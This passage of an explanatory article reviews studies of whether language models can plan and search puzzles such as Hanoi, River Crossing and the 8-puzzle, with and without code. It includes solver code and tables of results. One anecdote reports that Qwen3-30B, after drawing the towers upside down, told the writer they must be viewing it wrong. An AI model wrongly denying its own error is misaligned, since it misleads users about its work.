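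Notation errors can't explain these failures, because the software kept track of the disks. Su and colleagues suggest that a model can draw on solutions from its training data when it writes the whole list at once, but less so when it chooses one move from the middle of a puzzle. If that's right, some of the successes in the Apple study involved less planning than they seemed to. But the evidence is thin. Su and colleagues ran each test once, on two models, and used only the versions without reasoning training in the one-move setup. They also saw no answer cut short by their 30,000-token limit when they asked for full move lists for up to eight disks, which is hard to reconcile with Lawsen's formula.

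Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also asked for one move at a time but got the opposite result. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, to solve Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Their system made a fresh request for every move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model answered with the next move and the position that would follow. The system threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, which Meyerson and colleagues had found to be signs of confusion. It kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers agree with each other, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the chance of getting all s moves right is

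(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If the model's accuracy per move (p) is 99.9% and an answer needs a lead of three votes (k) to win, the chance of a perfect million-move solution is about 99.9%. Without voting, it is practically zero. At 99% accuracy, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance, but a four-vote lead raises it to 99%. The formula assumes every move is equally hard, which wasn't quite true, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

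Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks to the tower. This suggests that models fail on long lists because they have to make many correct moves in a row while keeping track of a growing text, and not because they can't apply the rule to a large tower. The results probably differ from those of Su and colleagues because of the strategy in the prompt, the short prompts and the voting, though nobody has tested these one at a time in the two setups.

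None of this shows that gpt-4.1-mini can find a plan. Meyerson and colleagues say explicitly that they tested the execution of clear instructions, not the insight needed to work out a strategy. They add that models often suggest the same strategy when asked.

### A hundred pairs and five pairs

River Crossing shows the difference between a long solution and a hard one more clearly. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran it using only solvable puzzles, again with ten trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, in up to 200 crossings. It did worst, and used the most tokens, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

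When the boat holds four, a simple procedure solves the 100-pair puzzle. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across. No pair ever separates, so the rule about actors and agents is always satisfied. The solution takes 98 round trips and a last crossing, for a total of 197 crossings. This result has been taken as a sign of strong reasoning, but the model had to notice the pattern, which took a little planning, and then write it out many times.

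A boat for three doesn't allow this, because if one pair crosses and the same pair comes back, everyone is where they started. The pairs have to split up, and then nearly every crossing risks breaking the rule. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the five-pair puzzle to problems in the narrow band between easy and impossible, which are also hard for ordinary search programs. Few sequences of moves solve such problems, and intuition is little help in finding them. The low scores on these puzzles are better evidence of weak search than anything in the Hanoi results.

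Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in the Apple study. Gemini may not have searched for the answer, though, because the puzzle is very old and its solution is easy to find online. The critic who reran the Hanoi test noticed that models did much better on the river-crossing puzzle when the prompt used its traditional names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it was about actors and agents. A model working from the rules alone should do about equally well with either wording.

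### Search without code

The 8-puzzle is a better test of whether models can find a plan. It has eight numbered tiles on a 3-by-3 grid, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the one empty space until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a random one. Each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer, so the answer is always short enough to write down. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the same 50 puzzles without code or other tools. Any legal solution counted, even a very long one.

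With only the rules in the prompt, GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles. It did best, at 30%, when the prompt also included three worked examples of a simple search. The search chose moves by adding up how far each tile was from its place, as if the other tiles weren't in the way. The researchers had supplied this heuristic, which comes from a relaxed version of the puzzle. GPT-5-mini never got above 8% on its first attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, solved none.

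Schepanowski and Ling then let the models continue from the last legal position before a mistake, with up to three more attempts. When they also told GPT-5-Thinking what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution had, its success rate rose to 68%. It used an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle, and its solutions averaged 49 moves, compared with 21 for the shortest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached at most 18%, both by trying again from the saved position without feedback. Part of the improvement therefore came from the software, which discarded each bad move and kept the earlier progress.

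Many of the failures on this puzzle were illegal moves, which suggests that the models had lost track of the board. To test planning separately, Schepanowski and Ling gave the models the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and asked them to choose the next one. No model solved any of the puzzles. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier position. GPT-5-mini usually continued until it reached the limit of 50 moves. Its roughly 47 legal moves per puzzle brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places in total.

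Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models have weak heuristics even when something else keeps track of the board. But this setup makes search unusually difficult. The model had to plan from scratch at each move, without its earlier reasoning or a record of the positions it had visited. It could avoid undoing its last move, but it could not recognize a board from six moves earlier. Most search programs would also fail if they lost their memory after every step. The 30% and 68% figures are a better guide to what GPT-5-Thinking can do, because in those tests it could at least work through a whole plan before answering.

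Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked at which parts of planning improve as models do. They put 1,040 questions to models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are legal now or what an action would change. Others were about everything that could happen later, such as whether a situation is reachable or which facts, called landmarks, must become true at some point in every successful plan.

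Huang and colleagues fitted the answers with a statistical model from educational testing. The best-fitting version, after allowing for complexity, gives each language model two abilities, handling the single steps in a question and handling its wider structure, and multiplies the chances of success on each. A language model with a 90% chance on the single steps and a 20% chance on the wider structure would answer correctly 18% of the time, and perfecting the single steps would raise this only to 20%. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were better at the single steps but barely better at the wider structure. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording positions to explore, positions already visited and dead ends. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven were no more accurate overall than with ordinary reasoning.

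Wentworth's shopper plans a trip by noticing what any workable trip must satisfy, so a weakness with landmarks would affect the part of search that saves the most work. But the questions can be harder than planning itself, because someone can find one good route without being able to prove that a place is unreachable or list every town that all routes pass through. The results from these small models also may not hold for the largest ones.

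*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* provides the strongest evidence that models can search unaided. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models that had no tools with planners, which are programs built to search for plans. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Each task, written in a formal language, listed the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and a separate program checked every plan.

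Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, DeepSeek-R1 157 and the older GPT-4.1 20. Some of the models' plans ran to hundreds of steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729, more than the ten-disk Hanoi solution. Any plan that worked counted as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues note that planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan, and that they use far less computing power.

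To see how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. The number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognized four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. It lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never identified, but it should have lost more in the second group if recognition explained its success. This result is much better evidence that a model is working from the rules it has been given than the Apple puzzles can provide.

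The scores vary widely by domain, and not all of them reflect search. In Blocksworld, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every planner, it often put all the blocks on the table and built the goal from scratch, a well-known procedure that always works. The models also did especially well in domains where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in one of these. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can't undo some mistakes, such as pushing a box into a corner. GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks (33%), close to GPT-5-Thinking's 30% on the 8-puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 15, or 14 with scrambled names. The best model therefore solved about two-thirds as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, a planner designed for this kind of problem, which solved 22. Knowing the game doesn't reveal the solution to a new level, so the models' successes in Sokoban probably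 took some search.

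## What the model contributes when it writes a solver

A model that writes a solver program doesn't have to find the plan itself, but someone still has to formalize the problem by choosing a way to represent positions, stating the allowed moves and stating a test for having reached the goal. Someone also has to choose a search method and, for larger problems, supply heuristics. The computer then runs the search, and the result has to be checked. How many of the six tasks other than running the search the model does varies a great deal, and so does what we can learn about the model from a correct answer.

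### River Crossing as a program

River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two is small enough to follow from start to finish. It has at most 2^7 = 128 positions, because each of the six people and the boat is on one of two banks.

The safety rule excludes most of the possible positions. A group is safe if it contains no agents, or if every actor in it has their own agent there. When all three agents are on the same bank, the actors can be anywhere, which gives 8 arrangements per bank, or 16 in total. When the agents are split up, every actor has to be with their own agent, which gives 6 more. The boat can be on either side in each of these 22 arrangements, so 44 positions obey the rule.

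A Python program for the puzzle could look like this:

```
from collections import deque
from itertools import combinations

def solve(pairs, seats):
    people = frozenset((role, i) for role in ("actor", "agent")
                       for i in range(pairs))

    def safe(group):
        actors = {i for role, i in group if role == "actor"}
        agents = {i for role, i in group if role == "agent"}
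        return not agents or actors <= agents

    def successors(near, boat_near):
        bank = near if boat_near else people - near
        for size in range(1, seats + 1):
            for load in combinations(bank, size):
                after = near - set(load) if boat_near else near | set(load)
                if safe(load) and safe(after) and safe(people - after):
                    yield load, (after, not boat_near)

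    start = (people, True)
    found = {start: []}
    queue = deque([start])
    while queue:
        state = queue.popleft()
        if not state[0]:                  # goal: near bank is empty
            return found[state]
        for load, new in successors(*state):
            if new not in found:
                found[new] = found[state] + [load]
                queue.append(new)
    return None                           # no plan exists
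```

The program represents a position by the set of people on the near bank and the side the boat is on. The function `safe` encodes the rule, and `successors` lists every position reachable in one legal crossing. The loop at the end is a breadth-first search that never explores a position twice. It works outwards one crossing at a time, so the first plan it finds uses the fewest possible crossings.

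For three pairs and two seats, it returns a plan of 11 crossings. In the plan below, a, b and c are the actors and A, B and C are their agents. The last column gives how many positions the search first reaches at that depth.

| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b go over | c, A, B, C | a, b | 9 |
| 2 | a comes back | a, c, A, B, C | b | 3 |
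| 3 | a, c go over | A, B, C | a, b, c | 1 |
| 4 | a comes back | a, A, B, C | b, c | 3 |
| 5 | B, C go over | a, A | b, c, B, C | 3 |
| 6 | b, B come back | a, b, A, B | c, C | 3 |
| 7 | A, B go over | a, b | c, A, B, C | 3 |
| 8 | c comes back | a, b, c | A, B, C | 1 |
| 9 | a, b go over | c | a, b, A, B, C | 3 |
| 10 | a comes back | a, c | b, A, B, C | 6 |
| 11 | a, c go over | nobody | everyone | 1 |

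The search finds 37 positions, including the start. The program needs no insight to send a whole pair back at the sixth crossing, because no other legal crossing at that point leads to a new position.

To try six pairs with a boat for three, we only have to change the two numbers. The puzzle now has 13 yes-or-no facts and at most 8,192 positions, of which 380 obey the rule. The search reaches 188 of them and then finds no new ones, so no plan exists. It never gets more than three agents across. With four pairs on the near bank, all four agents would have to leave together, but the boat holds only three. This agrees with Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' general condition that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple study at first counted unsolvable puzzles like this one as failures by the models.

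The goal is just as easy to change. If the goal test requires all the agents to be on the far bank and all the actors on the near bank, the same program returns a plan of eight crossings, such as the first eight in the table. So the program is retargetable within its puzzle. It can't plan how to stack blocks, but its last part, the search loop, could if someone replaced the positions, moves and goal test.

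With so few positions, the program doesn't need a heuristic, though relaxing the puzzle's rules would supply one. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out that each round trip in a boat for k people gets at most k − 1 more people across, since somebody has to bring the boat back. Without the safety rule, six people in a boat for two therefore need nine crossings, so the true answer is at least nine. The paper gives no single formula for the true answer and uses breadth-first search to find it.

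A model that writes this whole program does everything except run it. Because Shojaee and colleagues stated the rules in full in their prompts, much of the formalization would be translating those rules into code. The model would still have to recognize that seven facts are enough and that the search should keep a record of the states it has visited.

The model would also have to avoid adding rules of its own. If it assumed that only one person ever rows back, which is a reasonable guess since the aim is to get people across, the sixth crossing would be impossible and the program would report that three pairs can't cross. If the program left out the safety rule, it would return an illegal plan of nine crossings. In both cases the search would run correctly, but on the wrong puzzle. A simulator with its own copy of the rules would detect the illegal plan but not the false report, because there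 would be no plan to simulate.

### Reciting a recipe

The recursive Hanoi program doesn't record where the disks are, list the legal moves or test for the goal. It prints moves in a fixed order, and they solve the puzzle because whoever devised the method had already worked out that they would.

A writer for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, asked Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model that runs on a laptop, for a Python program that solves the puzzle. The program worked perfectly, which the writer had expected because many code collections and tutorials include such a program. The writer then asked for a graphical animation. The new program made the right moves but drew the towers upside down, with large disks resting on small ones. When the writer pointed this out, the model reasoned for a long time and replied that the writer must be looking at it the wrong way. This is one anecdote, but it's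 what we would expect from a model that remembered the solution method well and had a weaker grasp of what the moves looked like.

Even with disks, the recipe can't start from a scrambled arrangement. It has no heuristics because it splits the problem the same way every time and never has to choose between alternatives.

A model could also write a search program for Hanoi. There are 3^n arrangements of n disks, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the disks on a peg can be stacked in only one order. Eight disks have 6,561 arrangements, few enough for breadth-first search. Such a program could start from any arrangement and handle a change in the rules. If a new rule banned moves between the first and third pegs, the usual recipe would fail, but the search program would need only one more line. It would find a plan of 6,560 moves, which visits every arrangement. The recipe is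 the better choice for the ordinary puzzle, so a model isn't wrong to write it, but we can't tell from this whether the model could have written anything else.

### Describing the problem and letting a standard method search

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, proposed asking a model for only the formalization. They described a type of problem to GPT-4 and asked for two Python functions: a successor function, which does the same job as `successors` above, and a goal test. A person who understood the problem checked the code and told the model about any errors. The researchers then plugged the functions into their own breadth-first search or, for crosswords, a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it gets stuck and then backs up.

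One of their problems was the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A position is a list of the numbers that remain. Two numbers can produce up to six results, since subtraction and division work in either order. Four numbers contain six pairs, so the first step leads to at most 36 positions. Each of those has three pairs and leads to at most 18 more, for 648 after the second step. Each of those has one pair and leads to at most 6, for 3,888 after the third. With the starting position, the total is at most 4,573.

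Katz and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times for each type of problem. This table shows the average number of attempts and how long the fastest and slowest of the five programs took on the whole set of problems.

| Problem | Instances | Attempts at the successor function | Attempts at the goal test | Time for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
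| Small crosswords | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |
| Blocks World | 502 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.6 to 9.7 seconds |
| Logic questions | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

All the programs got every instance right, including one hand in the 24 Game that had no solution, which was reported correctly. Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes and judges each step of the search, had solved 75% of a sample of 100 hands. Katz and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts would need about 102,000 calls to the model for the full set. Their method needed 2.2 calls because it uses the model only before the search begins.

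The perfect scores are weaker evidence of planning than they look. If both functions are correct, a complete search can't fail given enough time, so the scores measure only whether GPT-4 and the person checking it got the formalization right. The instances were also small. The Blocks World puzzles had four or five blocks and at most 866 positions each, and the crosswords came with ten possible answers to each clue, one of them correct.

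The researchers did some of the formalization too. In their prompt for the 24 Game, they told GPT-4 that a position was a list of up to four numbers. The model had more freedom in Blocks World, and its choices affected how fast the programs ran. The fastest program was about 17 times as fast as the slowest, and the quick ones stored each position as a set of simple statements instead of nested lists.

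Katz and colleagues print GPT-4's code for the 24 Game, which contains a small example of the model narrowing the search. When the code subtracts, it keeps only the positive difference. This cuts the maximum number of positions from 4,573 to 2,731 without losing any solutions, because a later step can subtract where it would otherwise have added. GPT-4 may simply have picked this up from other people's code.

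The goal test in the same example works less well because it checks whether the last number equals exactly 24. The hand 3, 3, 8, 8 has the solution 8/(3 − 8/3), which an ordinary computer evaluates as 23.99999999999999. With this test, a search of every position would wrongly report that the hand has no solution.

Cao, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person in the loop with automatic tests. People still had to supply some examples of goals and legal moves, and a simple check for each domain. For the 24 Game, the check was that every step leaves one fewer number. When a test failed, the software sent the model the failing case and asked it to explain and fix the mistake. The three largest models they tested needed two to seven calls per domain on average (the minimum is two). Accuracy reached or came close to 100% in all five domains. These now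 included Sokoban, though only on 11 levels, which a fast planner could solve in under five seconds without a heuristic.

The errors along the way were mostly in the code for the moves. Several models wrote Blocks World functions that let the robot arm pick up a block while it was already holding one, which made the first block disappear. One Sokoban function checked for walls but not for other boxes, although the prompt said that a free square must contain neither, and the resulting program scored zero. Turning stated rules into code is therefore not trivial, and Cao and colleagues admit that code that passes the tests may still be wrong.

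This arrangement is easy to retarget. Katz and colleagues say that the 24 Game code needs only a small change to its goal test to play Countdown, a version with other target numbers. The range of problems the arrangement can handle depends on how many kinds the model can formalize. All the problems in their paper were well known, so GPT-4 may have remembered much of the code.

The arrangement has no way of making heuristics, which limits it to small problems. The 24 Game has about 274,000 positions with five numbers instead of four, and over 24 million with six. Cao, Katz and colleagues call the method a "division of labor" in *Thought of Search*, a web page with the same title as the original paper, and look to model-written heuristics for larger problems.

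### Writing the heuristics

*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes an experiment in which the model supplied only the heuristic. The experiment used eight domains from a planning competition, each with a complete formal description, so the model had no formalization to do. The prompt contained the domain's description, two sample tasks, parts of the planner's code and working heuristics for two other domains. The model had to write a Python function that estimates how many actions a position is from the goal.

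The planner, a simple one written for teaching, always continued from the position with the lowest estimate. The model's function could make the search faster or slower, but it couldn't produce an invalid plan, because the planner generated the moves.

For each domain, the researchers asked the model for 25 functions. Their software tried all of them on 99 practice tasks and kept the one that solved the most. It then used that function on 90 new test tasks, many of them far larger. In Blocksworld, the largest practice task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

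DeepSeek-R1's functions solved 373 of the 720 test tasks. Blind search in the same planner solved 120, and a standard heuristic called FF solved 243. FF estimates the length of a plan in a relaxed version of the task, where actions never undo anything. The best of six standard heuristics in Fast Downward, a much faster planner, solved 324, and the leading method for learning heuristics from practice tasks solved 371. Corrêa and colleagues put the total cost of using the models at about $7.

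The Blocksworld function the model wrote estimates how many actions are needed to reach the goal. For every block in the wrong place, it adds two actions for the block and two for each block above it. Suppose C is on B and B is on A, and the goal is to have C on the table, B on C and A on B. All three blocks are in the wrong place, so the function adds 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, which makes 12. Six actions are enough, because moving C and then B out of the way also puts them where they belong. The estimate is too high, but it still steers the search towards clearing the blocks at the bottom of the pile.

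In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. FF ignores this limit, so it treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts. It solved 30 of the 90 tasks, no more than blind search. R1's function solved 70. It assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a million to the estimate if there aren't enough, so the search avoids leaving spanners behind. The function also assumes that the worker is named Bob, as in the sample tasks.

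R1's functions solved 130 more tasks than FF, and these two domains account for 82 of them. Both have simple strategies that always work, although R1 didn't use them. R1's heuristics helped least in Sokoban, which has no such strategy and where a search most needs a good heuristic. R1's function solved 30 tasks there, compared with 24 for blind search, 31 for FF and 43 for the best of the standard heuristics in the faster planner.

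This is still the closest these experiments come to making heuristics for new kinds of problems, the ability Wentworth thinks a general search needs. One model made useful heuristics for several domains without special training in any of them. The main doubt is how new the domains were to it. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) raises this doubt about its own results and suggests disguising the names of the domains. In that study, the model relaxed tasks by writing programs that choose which parts of each task to keep, and the simplified tasks then provided estimates that are never too high. The resulting heuristics matched or beat the best systematic alternative in five of seven domains.

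Each of these heuristics works in only one domain. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, report the first model-written heuristics that work on any planning task and beat the best handmade ones. They had a model alter existing heuristic programs, measured how well and how quickly the new versions guided a search, and kept the most promising for further changes. Starting from a heuristic that gives no guidance worked better than starting from FF, which experts wrote, even when the result was a variant of FF. The model therefore didn't need to start from FF's code, though it may well have learned how FF works in training.

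### Handing the problem to an existing planner

A model can also leave both the search and the heuristics to existing software, such as a planner. The model describes the problem in a formal language such as PDDL, as planning competitions do, and the planner searches for a plan. Planners accept a very wide range of problems and goals, and they generate their own heuristics by methods such as FF's relaxation. The combined system can therefore do well on breadth, retargetability and heuristic-making, but the people who built the planner deserve nearly all the credit for the last two.

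The model contributes the translation, which isn't easy. Cao and colleagues consider model-written PDDL less reliable and hard to evaluate, which is one reason they asked for Python functions instead.

A constraint solver instead needs the problem described as a list of unknowns and a list of conditions, and it looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. An 11-crossing plan for the three-pair puzzle has seven yes-or-no facts at each of 12 moments, which makes 84 unknowns. The conditions cover who starts where, which groups are safe, and the rule that at most two people change banks per crossing, always with the boat.

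The model's program has to fix the number of moments in advance, so it would try one crossing, then two, and so on until the solver found a plan. With six pairs and a boat for three, it would run forever because no plan exists. To make it stop, the model would have to notice that a shortest plan never visits the same position twice, so no plan needs more than 8,191 crossings. Even here, the model may have to think about the problem as well as translate its wording.

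### Search by the program and search by the model

The four ways of solving a problem by program divide the work as follows. The entries for model-written functions and heuristics describe the experiments by Katz and colleagues and by Corrêa and colleagues. With the program for River Crossing, the model would also choose the search method.

| Part of the work | Hanoi recipe | Model-written moves and goal test | Model-written heuristic | Existing planner |
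|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing positions | Not needed | Researchers and model | Researchers | Model |
| Stating the moves | Fixed in the recipe | Model | Researchers | Model |
| Stating the goal test | Not needed | Model | Researchers | Model |
| Choosing the search method | No search | Researchers | Researchers | The planner's makers |
| Supplying heuristics | None | None | Model, with software picking the best | Planner |
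| Running the program | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Checking the result | Separate simulator, if any | Person or tests check the code | Planner allows only legal moves | Planner, by the model's own description |

The program searches in every column except the Hanoi recipe. It evaluates positions it could move to, discards some and returns a plan that meets an explicit goal. This would meet even the strict definition Hubinger and colleagues use, as long as we apply it to the program and not to the model.

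It's harder to tell whether the model searched while it was writing, because the finished code doesn't record what it considered. According to Oliver Sourbut's account, whether it searched depends on whether it would have rejected a bad proposal. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, models abandoned faulty functions and wrote better ones, but only after a test had identified the fault. In the two experiments on planning heuristics with the clearest selection process, software compared the candidates and chose between them. Gestrin and Seipp found that making the model reason for longer affected whether its programs compiled much more than it affected how good they were. This suggests that the good heuristics came more from the software's selection than from the model's own judgement of each candidate.

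These experiments show a search for better programs in which the model proposes candidates and something else does most of the evaluation. There is a little evidence of a model evaluating options itself. The O'Reilly writer relays a report that OpenAI's o3, working on a famous chess problem, found that its attempts were wrong and looked up the answer online. If the report is accurate, the model compared methods and sensibly chose to stop searching chess positions.

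A program that doesn't search might be the best evidence that the model itself searched. Corrêa and colleagues describe earlier work by Tom Silver and others, who asked models for short programs that solve every task in a domain by a direct strategy. If the domain were new and nobody had published a strategy for it, the model would have to find one, in its text or inside its network, before the program ran. The Hanoi program also follows a direct strategy without searching, but many tutorials explain that strategy, so the model could have remembered it. A working Hanoi program therefore isn't evidence that either the program or the model searched.

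## Puzzle results when models can run code

Models that can run code usually score much higher on puzzles, but how much of the result to credit to the model depends on who wrote the program that found the plan. The model wrote it in most of the studies below, though the researchers supplied a finished solver in the study with the most puzzles and the most elaborate theory.

### Apple's puzzles with an interpreter

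Song and colleagues reran the four Apple puzzles in July 2025 on two pairs of models: DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1, and Qwen 3 with its thinking mode off and on. They tested six puzzle sizes from 3 to 13, with five attempts at each. For the tests with Python, they gave the model Apple's description of the puzzle and asked for a program. An interpreter then ran the program the model had written, and the output counted as the answer. The table gives the number of successes out of five with Python.

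| Model | Reasoning model? | Hanoi | Checker Jumping | River Crossing | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 | No | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

One row per model is enough because each model got the same score at every size. The paper doesn't explain this. Most likely, each program took the size as an input and worked either for all sizes or for none. If so, each score is based on five programs, not thirty separate attempts.

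No model solved Hanoi with nine or more disks using text alone. Song and colleagues also had the model write a program-like procedure and work through it in text, without an interpreter, and scores were still zero from nine disks upwards. The prompts for the two methods differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the improvement came from having a computer carry out the steps, not from reasoning in code.

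The Blocks World results are more informative about the models. There are about 650 billion ways to arrange 13 blocks in three stacks, too many for a plain breadth-first search, so a program that works at that size almost certainly uses a direct procedure or a good heuristic. The two reasoning models wrote a working program in all ten attempts, and the two ordinary models in three out of ten. All four had the same interpreter, so the difference came from the programs they wrote. For the ordinary models, using Python even lowered the success rate on small puzzles. DeepSeek-V3 solved the three-block puzzle four times out of five in text but only once with a program, because a faulty program can fail on easy cases too.

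Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models with tools consistently beat ordinary models with tools. Their results support this for Blocks World and for River Crossing with DeepSeek, but the two kinds of model tied on the other puzzles. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (October 2025) compares models that can run code with reasoning models, and reports that the models with code can perform better. The two findings are compatible because Song and colleagues gave the interpreter to both kinds of model.

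Song and colleagues say that they kept Apple's boat sizes for River Crossing, which means the boat holds three people in the larger puzzles. No plan can get more than five pairs across in a boat that size, yet they credit DeepSeek-R1 with four successes out of five for seven, nine, eleven and thirteen pairs. Either they used a bigger boat for those puzzles or their checker accepted plans that break the rules. Only the scores for three and five pairs are plausible as reported. If the checker was at fault, the Blocks World scores may be wrong too.

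No model solved Checker Jumping at any size, with or without Python. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools. But the size of the search can't explain why the programs failed on the smaller versions. With three checkers on each side, the seven cells allow only 140 arrangements, and a correct breadth-first search would find the 15-move solution almost instantly. The models may have misread a rule, for example by allowing a jump over a checker of the same colour, or printed the moves in a format that the scoring program rejected. The output of the model's program was the final answer, so the model couldn't see the result and correct such a mistake. A scoring fault is also possible, since all four models failed at every size.

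### River Crossing in ChatGPT

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) tried River Crossing puzzles in ChatGPT for *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed every puzzle beyond the trivial ones, including the one with five pairs and a boat for three. It sometimes declared a solvable puzzle "logically impossible".

With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, solved puzzles with two to five pairs. The models formalized the puzzles themselves, chose a search method, typically breadth-first search, and wrote and ran the code. The three-pair puzzle was easier than Apple's version because the boat held three people instead of two.

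On a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o rejected an exhaustive search as infeasible, made up a rule for choosing who crosses, and ran it. This produced a complete list of crossings that broke the safety rule. GPT-4o missed the error, which Khan and colleagues' simulator found. o4-mini also started with a faulty method, but it simulated the crossings in Python, which showed that the method failed, and switched to moving people in pairs. It checked the new method before giving a correct answer.

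Khan and colleagues accept GPT-4o's conclusion that an exhaustive search was infeasible. Whether it is feasible depends on how a program represents the puzzle. Recording which bank each of the 40 people and the boat is on takes 41 yes-or-no facts, which allow about 2.2 trillion positions, but only 6.3 million of these obey the safety rule. The pairs are also interchangeable, so a program can record just the number of actors and agents on each bank. If all the agents are on one bank, only the number of actors on the near bank matters, which gives 21 cases for each bank the agents could be on. If the agents are split up, every actor must be with their own agent, so only the number of pairs on the near bank matters, which gives 19 more cases. The boat can be on either side, so the total is 2 × (21 + 21 + 19) = 122 positions, which a program could search in a fraction of a second. Neither model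 seems to have found this simplification, which is the kind that makes a search program powerful.

o4-mini instead found the repeating pattern that Gemini 2.5 Pro later used for 100 pairs without running any code, so the interpreter wasn't essential for this puzzle. Its main use for o4-mini was to expose a bad plan. Khan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as having first-order agency, which means that it can carry out a plan, and o4-mini as having second-order agency, which means that it can also evaluate and revise one. This is a lot to conclude from a few ChatGPT conversations, and another attempt might have gone differently. Their proposal to test models both with and without tools doesn't depend on those labels.

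### A puzzle with a solver supplied

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main puzzle, PermutationProbe, starts with 8, 12 or 16 items in order, which the model has to rearrange into a given new order by swapping neighbours. To turn 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, 2, for example, it can swap the last two items and then the first two. The researchers generated 5,000 of these puzzles, which needed between 1 and 60 swaps. They accepted any list of swaps that produced the right order, even if it was longer than necessary.

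The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and four models from the Llama and Qwen families that they ran themselves. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored between 17% and 42% without a tool and between 76% and 94% with one.

The prompt told the model that it had a finished breadth-first-search solver, gave it the starting and target orders, and showed it the exact command to type. The model had to issue the command and report the answer. It didn't have to write the rules in code or choose a search method. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to formatting and copying errors. The gap of more than 50 points therefore measures the value of having a correct solver, and doesn't show whether these models could have written one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an exact solver gives an upper limit on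 the benefit of tools.

The puzzle doesn't need a search anyway. A program can bring the item that belongs in first place to the front, one swap at a time, then do the same for second place, and so on:

```
def swaps(start, target):
    row, plan = list(start), []
    for place, item in enumerate(target):
        for i in range(row.index(item), place, -1):
            row[i - 1], row[i] = row[i], row[i - 1]
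            plan.append((i, i + 1))
    return plan
```

This always gives a shortest solution. It is a version of a sorting method that beginners learn, and most of the twelve models could probably have written it. Guo and colleagues say that breadth-first search solves their puzzles in under 0.1 seconds. A plain search can't be that fast on the deeper puzzles, since 12 items can be arranged in 479 million ways and 16 items in about 21 trillion. Either their solver used a shortcut or the time applies only to small puzzles.

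### Errors that grow with length

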